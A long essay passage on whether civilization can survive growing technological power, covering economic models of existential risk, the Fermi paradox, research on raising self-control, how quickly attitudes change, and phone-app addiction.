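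Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next pound to them. When it is 1.5, the value drops by nearly two-thirds. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. At 1, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow. Below 1, it settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, and cite several economic studies in support of a value above 1.

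In their simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 per cent, as in the example with 1,000 actors. The hazard starts to fall around the middle of this century, and its rate of decline eventually approaches 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of surviving for ever, starting from now, is about 65 per cent. The simulation is more an illustration than a forecast, since they took the 0.1 per cent from an often-cited figure by the economist Nicholas Stern.

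That safety requires a great deal of collective restraint. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, the share of potential output that people consume eventually falls by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years. People still get richer, because consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year, but they forgo a growing share of what they could have had. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the true sacrifice was much larger, since that figure leaves out the cost of regulation.

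If the mechanism works, holding technology back can be dangerous, because a society that stopped at today's level would face today's hazard for ever and eventually be destroyed. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states in its abstract that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. But the gain from going faster may be small. In the 2024 simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the danger instead comes from developing new technologies, so that each discovery carries its own risk of catastrophe, stopping altogether is safest.

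Much of the good news depends on assuming that β is larger than α, meaning that people can always lower the hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety. If this is false, the only way to avoid catastrophe in the model is for consumption to fall towards zero. In an earlier version that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research runs into diminishing returns. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that other formulas could replace this one, so the exact threshold for γ should not carry much weight.

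A more serious weakness is the assumption that a single planner sets x for everyone and chooses well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early version, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Giving each firm more resources always brought the expected arrival forward, but it could raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a threshold the firms were on. Wealth also does little about a reckless actor. A rich country can pay for police and defences against him, but its own growing caution does not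 change his P.

### Whether the silent sky is evidence

Sotos thinks his model could explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. If E were a million and P one in a billion, the median civilization would last about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would be left after 56,000 years. That is about one survivor if every star in the visible universe had a civilization. But the result holds only if EP stays constant in every civilization. If even one in a thousand lowered its hazard as in the table above, a good share of those would last.

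In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) blames AI for this rarity. He expects civilizations to build superintelligent machines before they can settle other planets, and so to last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic estimates of how often life and intelligence arise, this would leave one or two civilizations in the Galaxy at any time. With biologists' estimates, which he acknowledges are many orders of magnitude lower, the Galaxy would be almost empty however long civilizations lasted. One objection is that a machine that had destroyed its makers might itself spread through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a related objection, that a civilization with advanced AI and autonomous industry should at least send out quiet probes.

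In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate that if intelligent life is common, the lack of detected signals from other civilizations limits the lifetimes of technological civilizations to about 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord challenged the assumption that other civilizations are common. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a single best guess for each step from star to civilization, which hides how uncertain some steps are. If a galaxy like ours were equally likely to contain 1,000 civilizations or none, the average would be 500, even though there would be a 50% chance of none. When they used the full range of uncertainty for each step, they found a substantial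 chance that we are alone. If we are, the lack of alien signals is not evidence about how civilizations end.

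## Can individual self-control be raised?

Self-control is one of the few influences on P, each actor's yearly chance of ending civilization, that psychologists have tried to change in controlled experiments. They have done this by training adults and teaching children. Their results depend on how they measure self-control, because the usual measures correlate only weakly with one another.

### How psychologists measure it

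Many researchers measure self-control with questionnaires. In *No gene by stressful life events interaction on individual differences*, 7,090 Dutch adults rated how true eight statements were of them, including "I am impulsive or act without thinking". Others use inhibition tasks. In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and must name the ink colour. In the go/no-go task, they press a button for most symbols but hold back for one. A third approach is the delay task, and the best-known example is the marshmallow test.

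People who do well on one questionnaire usually do well on another. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* compared five questionnaires with five laboratory tasks and found that most of the questionnaires correlated strongly with each other, but the tasks hardly correlated with the questionnaires. Duckworth and Kern found much the same in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 282 samples. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* reports that their correlations between inhibition and planning tasks and people's own ratings ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, one measure accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

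Self-control tasks correlate weakly with questionnaires partly because task scores contain random error. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations of the Stroop* found that Stroop scores were a poor guide to how one person's performance changed between occasions. The tasks also leave out most of what makes self-control hard. The Stroop task involves no temptation, and almost anyone can make an effort for five minutes while an experimenter watches. On a questionnaire, people describe what they usually do over months when nobody is watching.

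*Decomposing Self-Control* tried to close the gap between task scores and people's ratings of their own self-control with a new task that included real temptations. Scores on the new task correlated with the ratings at 0.19, mainly because of the part with the temptations. In the same people, scores on the Stroop task, an anagram task and a delay task showed no relation to the ratings. A training course could therefore make people faster at the Stroop task without making them drink less, so it matters which measure improved.

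### What twins show

Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while non-identical twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in self-control, and other people don't treat them more alike, then genes explain the difference. Willems, Boesen and colleagues (2019), in *The heritability of self-control*, pooled 31 twin studies covering 33,276 people. The correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.28 between non-identical twins. Doubling the gap gives an estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences:

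2 × (0.58 − 0.28) = 0.60

The figure varied with who did the rating. It was 75 per cent when parents rated their children, 53 per cent when people rated themselves and 41 per cent when researchers observed them. Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, since the same parent often rates both.

A heritability of 60 per cent does not prevent average self-control from rising, because it describes differences between people, not a limit on the average. If every school taught its pupils to wait two minutes longer for a treat, every child would improve, but twins would be exactly as alike as before and heritability would not change. Similarly, height is highly heritable but has risen a great deal in many countries as people have eaten better.

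Genes can also act through the way other people behave. *Individual differences in adolescent self-control* (Willems, Li et al., 2024) describes studies in which adolescents genetically prone to impulsiveness had more self-control problems and received less closeness or supervision from their parents. Identical twins tend to provoke similar treatment, so the effects of that treatment show up as genetic in twin studies, even though parents could learn to respond differently. *Out of Control* (Willems, de Zeeuw et al., 2020), a twin study of family conflict, concludes that conflict lowers adolescents' self-control directly and is also associated with genes that lower it.

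In one discouraging result from the twin studies, Willems and Boesen's team found little sign that growing up in the same home makes twins alike in self-control. Ordinary differences between homes therefore seem to matter less than many parents suppose. But the studies don't show what an unusual programme might do, because few of the families in them would have tried one.

### Three decades in Dunedin

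Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have followed 1,037 children born there between April 1972 and March 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the participants themselves rated the children's self-control. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) compared those ratings with how the participants were doing at 32, when 96 per cent of those still alive took part.

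According to Duke University's summary of the findings (2011), the children with less self-control grew up to have worse health, more addictions, more money trouble and more criminal convictions. This was still true after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class, and it held across the whole range, so children with slightly above-average self-control did worse than those well above average. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) found that teachers' ratings of children's self-control also predicted smoking well into middle age, using two British studies with a total of 21,132 participants.

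A bad home might cause both low self-control and a hard adult life. The Dunedin researchers tested this by studying 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking, failing at school and behaving antisocially at 12. The home the twins shared cannot explain this, although differences in their genes might.

A child's self-control can change. Dunedin children whose self-control improved did better as adults than their early scores predicted. The study was observational, though, so whatever helped them, perhaps a calmer home or a better school, could also have improved their adult lives in other ways. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, Richards and colleagues (2020), in *Robust longitudinal multi-cohort results*, found that average self-control rises during adolescence, often fastest in those who start low. But this is ordinary maturing, which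 each generation has to repeat.

### Whether willpower runs out

For years, the best-known argument for a ceiling on self-control was that willpower runs out with use. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the sweets, while others had to eat radishes instead. All of them then tried to solve an unsolvable puzzle. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes and the others after about 19. Baumeister concluded that resisting the sweets had used up a limited resource that persistence also requires. If he was right, a head of government who had kept her temper all day in a crisis would have less restraint left by the evening, however good her character.

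A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests, led by Martin Hagger, seemed to confirm the effect, with an average size of 0.62 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and an effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Hagger then organised *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.04. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues, covered 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people and found an effect of 0.06. Neither result differed reliably from zero. Vohs had worked closely with Baumeister, so it is hard to blame the second failure on hostile researchers.

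The most likely reason for the early success is that journals published the experiments that worked. The failures remove the main experimental support for the idea that one short act of restraint uses up the self-control available for the next. The laboratory tasks took only minutes, so people may still tire of restraining themselves over longer periods, such as a week of crisis talks with little sleep.

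### Whether practice makes it stronger

The fuel theory also offered hope that self-control could be raised. Baumeister compared self-control to a muscle, which tires with use but grows stronger with exercise. If he was right, practising restraint on something trivial should improve self-control in everything else. Researchers asked people to brush their teeth with the wrong hand, sit up straight, avoid slang or squeeze a handgrip, usually for two weeks, and then tested their self-control on something different, such as restraining aggression or giving up smoking.

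*Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) pooled 33 of these studies, with 2,616 participants, mostly students. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 62 per cent of untrained people. An earlier meta-analysis found a gain of 1.07, but from only nine studies, one of which reported an effect above 8.

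Even 0.30 is probably too high. Published studies found an average gain of 0.37, and unpublished ones only 0.13. Baumeister and his known collaborators found 0.51, and everyone else 0.22. When Friese and colleagues corrected for small, unsuccessful studies that were probably missing, one method gave 0.24 and another gave 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero. Gains were also smaller when the comparison group had its own task, which suggests that some people improved because they expected to. In *Does self-control improve with practice?*, Miles, Sheeran and colleagues gave their comparison groups tasks for this reason, and found no improvement after six weeks of training, either in the laboratory or in daily life.

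Training produced the largest improvement in the meta-analysis, 0.60, when people had to do something tiring before the test, compared with 0.21 when they did not. The larger figure measures resistance to ego depletion, though, and the large replications found barely any ego depletion.

It is also unclear how long the gains last. In the studies that tested people again later, typically after nine or ten days, the average effect was 0.18, compared with 0.31 just after training. There are so few of these studies that the drop could be due to chance. There is also no evidence here on whether two weeks of practice, such as brushing with the non-dominant hand, has any effect ten years later.

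### Teaching children

Children's programmes teach children ways to make resisting temptation easier, instead of just making them resist. A preschooler can learn to think of a marshmallow as a fluffy cloud, for example. CrimeSolutions' *Early self-control improvement programs* describes one kind of programme in which children learn to relax and then ask themselves where they are, what they are doing and what they should be doing.

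*Self-control interventions for children under age 10 for improving self-control and delinquency* (Piquero, Jennings and Farrington, 2010) reviewed 34 randomised studies with 4,386 children. Their 2016 update, written with others, covered 41 studies and found that the interventions improved self-control (average effect size 0.32) and reduced delinquency (0.27). The delinquency result matters more for the argument about power because it concerns harm to other people, not just test scores. The self-control results showed signs of publication bias here too, and the newest studies averaged only 0.23.

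A later review, *Effectiveness of universal self-regulation-based interventions*, covered 49 trials with 23,098 children and adolescents. It found consistent improvement in 33 of 50 programmes. School curricula succeeded in 16 of 21 cases, but mindfulness and yoga in only four of eight. These results are better than those for adult training, and the trials were much larger on average.

The main weakness is again the lack of evidence that the improvement lasts. EUCPN's *The effects of self-control programs with young people to reduce delinquency* notes that the researchers measured outcomes only up to about age 10 or 12. The Dunedin results make it reasonable to hope that a child who gains self-control at six will be less likely to commit a crime at 30. But the Dunedin children were not in a programme, and improvement from a programme may fade in a way that improvement from growing up does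 not.

If teachers kept improving these methods, self-control could grow cumulatively, contrary to premise 2. So far there is little sign of this, since newer programmes have not raised self-control more than older ones.

### Fifty years of marshmallows

The average wait in the marshmallow test rose by about two minutes without the programmes that researchers were testing. Pinker's *Kids Today Are Actually More Patient Than Kids 50 Years Ago* attributes this figure to the psychologist Stephanie Carlson, who compared children from the 1960s with 135 who took the test in New York in the 1980s and 540 who took it in the 2000s. Protzko (2020), in *Kids These Days!*, also found a rise, using a wider collection of marshmallow tests from about 50 years of research. Reason's *Gen Z and Millennials Are Better Than Their Parents at Delaying Gratification* reports that only 16 per cent of those who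 tried to predict Protzko's result expected an improvement.

Children's patience rose about as much as average IQ over the same period, according to The Psychologist. IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade, or a fifth of a standard deviation, so children's patience may have risen by one standard deviation in 50 years. That would be about three times the average gain from a childhood programme. The spread of scores stayed the same, so impatient children seem to have improved along with patient ones. The rise also illustrates why heritability is no barrier to raising self-control, because genes cannot have changed much in two generations.

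The longer waits have several possible explanations, and not all of them involve more self-control. Carlson has suggested better nutrition and rising incomes. A child who has had a good breakfast and can have sweets at home may find a marshmallow less tempting. Children will also wait longer if they trust adults to bring the promised second marshmallow. More children now go to preschool, where they practise taking turns, and that would be a real gain in skill. A better understanding of the bargain would also be a real gain, and might explain why patience and IQ rose together.

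The families sampled may also have differed in ways that affect patience. Many of the children Carlson studied attended university-linked preschools, in different cities in different decades. Protzko's wider collection makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole rise, but all the children in it were under ten. Nobody has shown that today's adults are more patient than their grandparents were.

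### Avoiding temptation instead of resisting it

People with a lot of self-control seem to spend less time resisting temptation than others do, which suggests that self-control is not mostly a matter of strong will. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues had 205 German adults report their desires several times a day for a week. Those who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and had less to resist. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed students through a term. Students who met more temptations made less progress towards their goals, but trying harder to resist did not bring more progress.

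These studies only show correlations. People who happen to want what is good for them would also report few conflicts, even if they never avoided temptation. Angela Duckworth and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *A Stitch in Time* (2016). For a week, some college students changed their surroundings to make studying easier, for instance by putting their phones out of sight, while others relied on willpower. The first group came closer to meeting their study goals.

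This could explain why questionnaires and laboratory tasks disagree. A person who never keeps sweets in the house will rate her self-control highly, but in the laboratory someone else puts the temptation in front of her. It could also explain why brushing one's teeth with the non-dominant hand does so little, since it exercises an ability that self-controlled people rarely need.

So most of the room for improvement probably lies in arranging situations, either through habit or through a commitment device, which is an advance restriction on one's own later choices. But people can only avoid temptations they foresee, and a new technology can bring temptations that nobody has met before. A person in charge of a dangerous weapon also can't avoid it as easily as a dieter avoids a cake shop, so someone else usually has to arrange things so that he cannot act alone.

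### Fast enough?

With the number of dangerous actors growing by 2 per cent a year, the target is a fall in P of, say, 3 per cent a year. Nobody knows how a gain in self-control changes P, but a simplified example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose self-control follows a bell curve, and only people more than two standard deviations below today's average, about one in 44, would ever give way to a catastrophic impulse.

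Raising everyone's self-control by 0.30 would then cut their number by slightly more than half, which a 3 per cent yearly fall would take about 25 years to do. Raising it by 0.13, the lowest corrected figure for adult training, would cut their number by about a quarter, equal to roughly ten years of that fall. These delays are useful but happen only once, because training the next generation to the same standard would only preserve the gain. Continued gains would require training methods that keep improving.

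The marshmallow trend looks fast enough by the same arithmetic. A rise of one standard deviation in 50 years would cut the number of dangerous people to about one-seventeenth of its current level, while a 3 per cent yearly fall would cut it to between a fifth and a quarter over the same period. It is therefore possible for self-control to grow at the necessary rate.

Whether it has done so is much less certain. The example assumes that longer waits at age four mean fewer catastrophic impulses at age 50, which nobody has shown. The trend would also have to continue for generations, and the similar rise in IQ has already stopped or reversed in some countries. People with the least self-control may not improve with the average, especially if their trouble comes from drink, drugs or mental illness.

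Removing temptations can work much faster than raising self-control, because people don't have to change first. For example, a lock on the drinks cabinet works from the day someone fits it.

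## How quickly do people's beliefs and feelings adjust to new powers?

People have to want a safeguard before they add one, and whether they want it depends on what they believe and feel about the technology. Mental flexibility is how readily a mind changes its beliefs, feelings and habits when conditions change. Many people suppose that minds adapt more slowly than technology does, so that people invent a danger decades before they take it seriously.

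### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the slow adjustment of beliefs and customs to new technology its usual name, "cultural lag", in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He divided culture into a material part, such as tools and machines, and a non-material part, such as beliefs, customs and rules. He argued that the material part changes faster and faster because inventions build on one another, while ideals and customs are harder to replace than objects. Until they catch up, people live in what Ogburn called maladjustment.

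The standard example is the car. Cars became common and fast before towns had broad roads, traffic rules or separate lanes for horses, and in the meantime the streets were dangerous. The example fits the theory less well than it seems to, because roads are as material as cars, and it was the decision to build them that came late.

Critics also object that "lag" assumes a correct destination. In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), C. Wright Mills complained that the theory presents judgements about what ought to have changed as statements about timing. In October 2025, for instance, Gallup Korea put support for legal same-sex marriage in South Korea at 34 per cent, and some writers call this a cultural lag behind Japan, where support had reached about 70 per cent. A Korean conservative would say that South Korea isn't behind, because it isn't moving towards the same view.

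The objection is weaker where people agree on how to judge whether a rule or belief has fallen behind. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, so a town with cars but traffic rules made for horses is behind. For dangerous technologies, the test can be whether people's holding a belief makes catastrophe more likely. Few of the attitudes that sociologists have tracked can be judged by such a test, so the evidence mostly shows how fast people change, not whether they change for the better.

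### How little adults change

Sociologists can measure how readily people's views change by asking the same people the same questions several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years. They compared two explanations for changed answers. In the first, active updating, experience changes a person's view, and the new view lasts until something else changes it. In the second, a person has a settled disposition from earlier in life, and a news story or a bad week shifts her answers only temporarily.

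The third interview helps to distinguish lasting change from wavering or mistakes. The survey asked 2,259 people whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If all 257 had been wavering or had made a mistake, about half, 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The surplus of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, is the only sign of lasting change.

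Most of the 183 questions gave a similar result. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them, and lasting change did not exceed 5 per cent of people on any question. On some subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, adults up to 30 were still changing their views but older adults were not. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, split the same data into 536 sets and applied a different statistical method. Settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71 per cent of the sets and active updating in 16 per cent. The rest were unclear.

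Reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home were the only items that favoured active updating every time. The gun result is hardly surprising, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. New habits seem to last best when an object or other people help maintain them. Similarly, students who moved their phones out of sight studied better than those who relied on willpower.

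Four years is a short time in which to detect change in a person. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, used surveys that followed some people for decades and concluded that adults do change lastingly. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lersch's average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, as Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. At that rate, someone who moved steadily in one direction from age 20 to 70 would end up about a third of a standard deviation from where she began. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, Edelmann and colleagues attributed less than 10 per cent of the systematic variation in answers to people changing during the surveys.

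This evidence has a gap that matters for the argument about power. If an event pushes everybody's answers the same way, Kiley and Vaisey's first method counts that as a change in the average, not as updating, and a frightening new weapon might be such an event. Their second method allows for shifts in the average, and most questions could be explained without one. But the interviews ran from 2006 to 2014, when no such weapon appeared. The nearest thing was the financial crisis, and confidence in banks was among the attitudes that showed the most lasting change.

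### Waiting for a new generation

Public opinion can change even if no adult changes their mind, because people die and others grow up. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. About 47 years later only a quarter did, yet The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* found that views had hardly changed among people born in the same period. The oldest group, born before 1928, had supported a ban most strongly, and its share of respondents had fallen from 49 per cent to zero. On six of the eight questions The Economist examined, generational replacement shifted public opinion more than individuals changing their minds did. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, looked at 178 survey variables and also judged replacement to be by far the strongest driver.

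Generational replacement may matter most for subjects that people avoid discussing. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, compared 56 questions in eight countries and found that the harder a topic was to talk about, the more changes in opinion depended on new generations. They suggest that people who never discuss a subject rarely learn that others have changed their minds about it. Adults might therefore adjust slowly to a danger too grim for casual conversation.

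New generations also don't tend to be more restrained. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* reports that recent generations were more liberal than the oldest on 62 per cent of variables and more conservative on only 5 per cent. But liberal attitudes are not the same as caution, and a generation that rejects cruel taboos can also reject useful ones.

### Attitudes that changed within a lifetime

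Views on homosexuality are the major exception. According to Gallup, support for legal same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. That is nearly five times the pace of the change in views on communist books. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) cites earlier research which found that views of same-sex relationships had liberalized much more through changes within generations than through younger generations replacing older ones. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting changes of mind on all six of their questions about gay rights.

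Kranjac and Wagmiller list several likely reasons. Campaigners came to argue about civil rights more than about religion, several states legalized same-sex marriage, and many more people learned that a friend, relative or colleague was gay. These changes happened at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

This case shows that adults can revise a strongly felt moral view, but it is less reassuring about weapons. People could learn from someone they already loved that their fears were mistaken, but they have no similar way to learn about a pathogen in a laboratory freezer. The change also removed a restraint that most people had come to think pointless, whereas a new power may require them to accept one that means giving something up.

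### Whether experts adjust faster

People who work on a technology see its effects first, so we might expect them to change their minds first. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance mainly because its opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a similar claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, and compared the small fields in which each had worked with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

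The death of a star scientist let new ideas into the field. Former collaborators published much less in it afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and after about five years this made up for the loss. Many of these newcomers came from other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

The result falls short of Planck's claim. It shows that outsiders stayed away while the star was alive, not that the star refused to listen to them, and an increase of 8.6 per cent hardly suggests that whole fields stand still until a star dies. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution.

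General education doesn't seem to make people more flexible either. Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80 per cent of the questions in the General Social Survey, lasting change accounted for less of the variation among graduates than among other people. College may make people's opinions more stable, although graduates also differ from others in age, class and other ways.

Azoulay's stars also complicate the idea that technology changes quickly while minds change slowly, because the people who invent things are as attached to old ideas as everyone else. Technology can still change faster than attitudes because fewer people have to change their minds. One laboratory can develop a new weapon while every other laboratory carries on as before, but people who want to forbid the weapon may first have to persuade half the voters.

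### Whether feeling keeps up with numbers

Günther Anders held that people can't feel in proportion to what their machines do. Psychologists and economists have tested a modest version of this claim by changing the number of victims and seeing whether people's responses change too.

In a well-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oily ponds. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992) reports average offers of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by a tenth. But the researchers also told people what share of all the birds this was, and anyone who thought about shares would have seen only a small change, from well under 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Households also have limited budgets, and nobody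 can pay $8,000 for every cause that is a hundred times larger than another.

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied the same problem with human lives for years. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), he, David Fetherstonhaugh and others asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. The grant was the same in both cases, but each life saved seemed to count for less when more people were in danger.

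In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let people who had just earned $5 give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.83, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. To try to correct this bias, the researchers explained it to another group. Gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, and gifts to the millions barely rose. If this is right, Anders's advice to stretch the imagination will be hard to follow, since knowing about the bias made people less generous to the one victim they could picture.

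Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated that experiment with 1,004 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023). They found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics, and no effect of the explanation. An earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found a correlation of only 0.05 between describing a single identified victim and people's willingness to help.

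The failed replication weakens the claim that one victim moves people more than millions do. Anders needs only the weaker claim that millions don't move people millions of times more, and that still holds, since in the repeated experiment the millions moved people no more than one girl did. But good decisions may not depend on such feelings. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people who saw only one of two appeals gave more to a single identified child than to a group of eight, while people who saw both together gave more to the group. Comparing the appeals let them take the numbers into account. A health ministry does the same whenever it ranks vaccines by lives saved, which doesn't require officials to feel grief in proportion to the number of deaths.

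### Ten bits a second

Human thought is slow by the standards of machines. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for other skills, including memorizing a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.

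Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate of ten bits a second leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep a person upright. They have a good point, but it applies more to balance and grip than to deliberate choice, for which ten bits a second may be about right.

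Even so, a rate of ten bits a second doesn't explain why attitudes change slowly. Someone who goes from wanting a book banned to wanting it allowed has changed a single yes-or-no answer, which would take a fraction of a second at that rate. Inventors work at the same rate as everyone else, so the rate can't explain why invention would outpace attitudes either. Societies also learn in parallel. At ten bits a second each, eight billion people together process 80 billion bits a second, though much of that is repetition, and writing can pass one person's years of work to another in an afternoon.

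The rate does matter when one person has to decide quickly and alone. A leader with ten minutes to judge whether a missile warning is real can process about 6,000 bits, roughly the information in 1,200 words of English. If the system that raised the alarm is complicated, she will have to trust someone else's account of it.

### The speed of a mind, a generation and a culture

A person can accept a new fact in seconds, but their general outlook may hardly change after the age of 30. A head of government aged 75 may therefore judge a new weapon by opinions he formed 45 years earlier, before it existed. The same stubbornness also protects good habits. An officer who learned as a cadet that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons is unlikely to abandon that belief because of one angry speech.

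Generational replacement changes attitudes more slowly than weapons programmes develop. Szilard conceived of the chain reaction 12 years before Hiroshima. If public opinion had shifted at the same rate as answers to the communist books question, it would have moved by about four percentage points in that time. Replacement would also be unlikely to improve restraint as much as survival might require. The adult population takes very roughly 50 years to turn over, so for P to fall by 3 per cent a year through replacement alone, each new generation would need a P only about a fifth as high as that of the people it replaced, and their grandchildren would have to reduce it by the same proportion again.

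A culture can change faster than people's beliefs or feelings, because much of it exists outside their minds. In 1955, 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a proposal to drive on the right. The government later decided to switch anyway, and workers prepared new signs and junctions across the country. Early on the morning of 3 September 1967, drivers switched permanently to the right.

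## Does technology weaken self-control or supply it?

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, new signs and junctions helped drivers do what they already meant to do. Designers can also arrange surroundings so that people do what they had meant to avoid. In the five-step argument, technological capability and self-control are separate quantities, one growing quickly and the other slowly or not at all. But if technology changes how well people restrain themselves, premise 2 depends partly on what engineers build and who pays them.

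### Apps that override their users' plans

In 2020, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far phone apps lead people to break their own plans (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up an average of 153 minutes a day. They defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which a person uses something more than she would have chosen in advance.

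To test for habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

To test for self-control problems, the economists let 60 per cent of participants, chosen at random, set daily limits for each app. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people could reopen it only after a delay or not until the next day. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent set one tight enough to matter. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who were happy with how much they scrolled would have had no reason to set such limits. On average, participants would give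 up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two tests to estimate how much use came from self-control problems. A price of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, so cutting it by an hour would take about $2.68. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have (2.68 × 24.3/60), which the economists took as the strength of the temptation. They also estimated that an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute more in the next period and a tenth in the one after. Over the long run, these carry-over effects roughly double the 24 minutes to 48, which is 31 per cent of average use.

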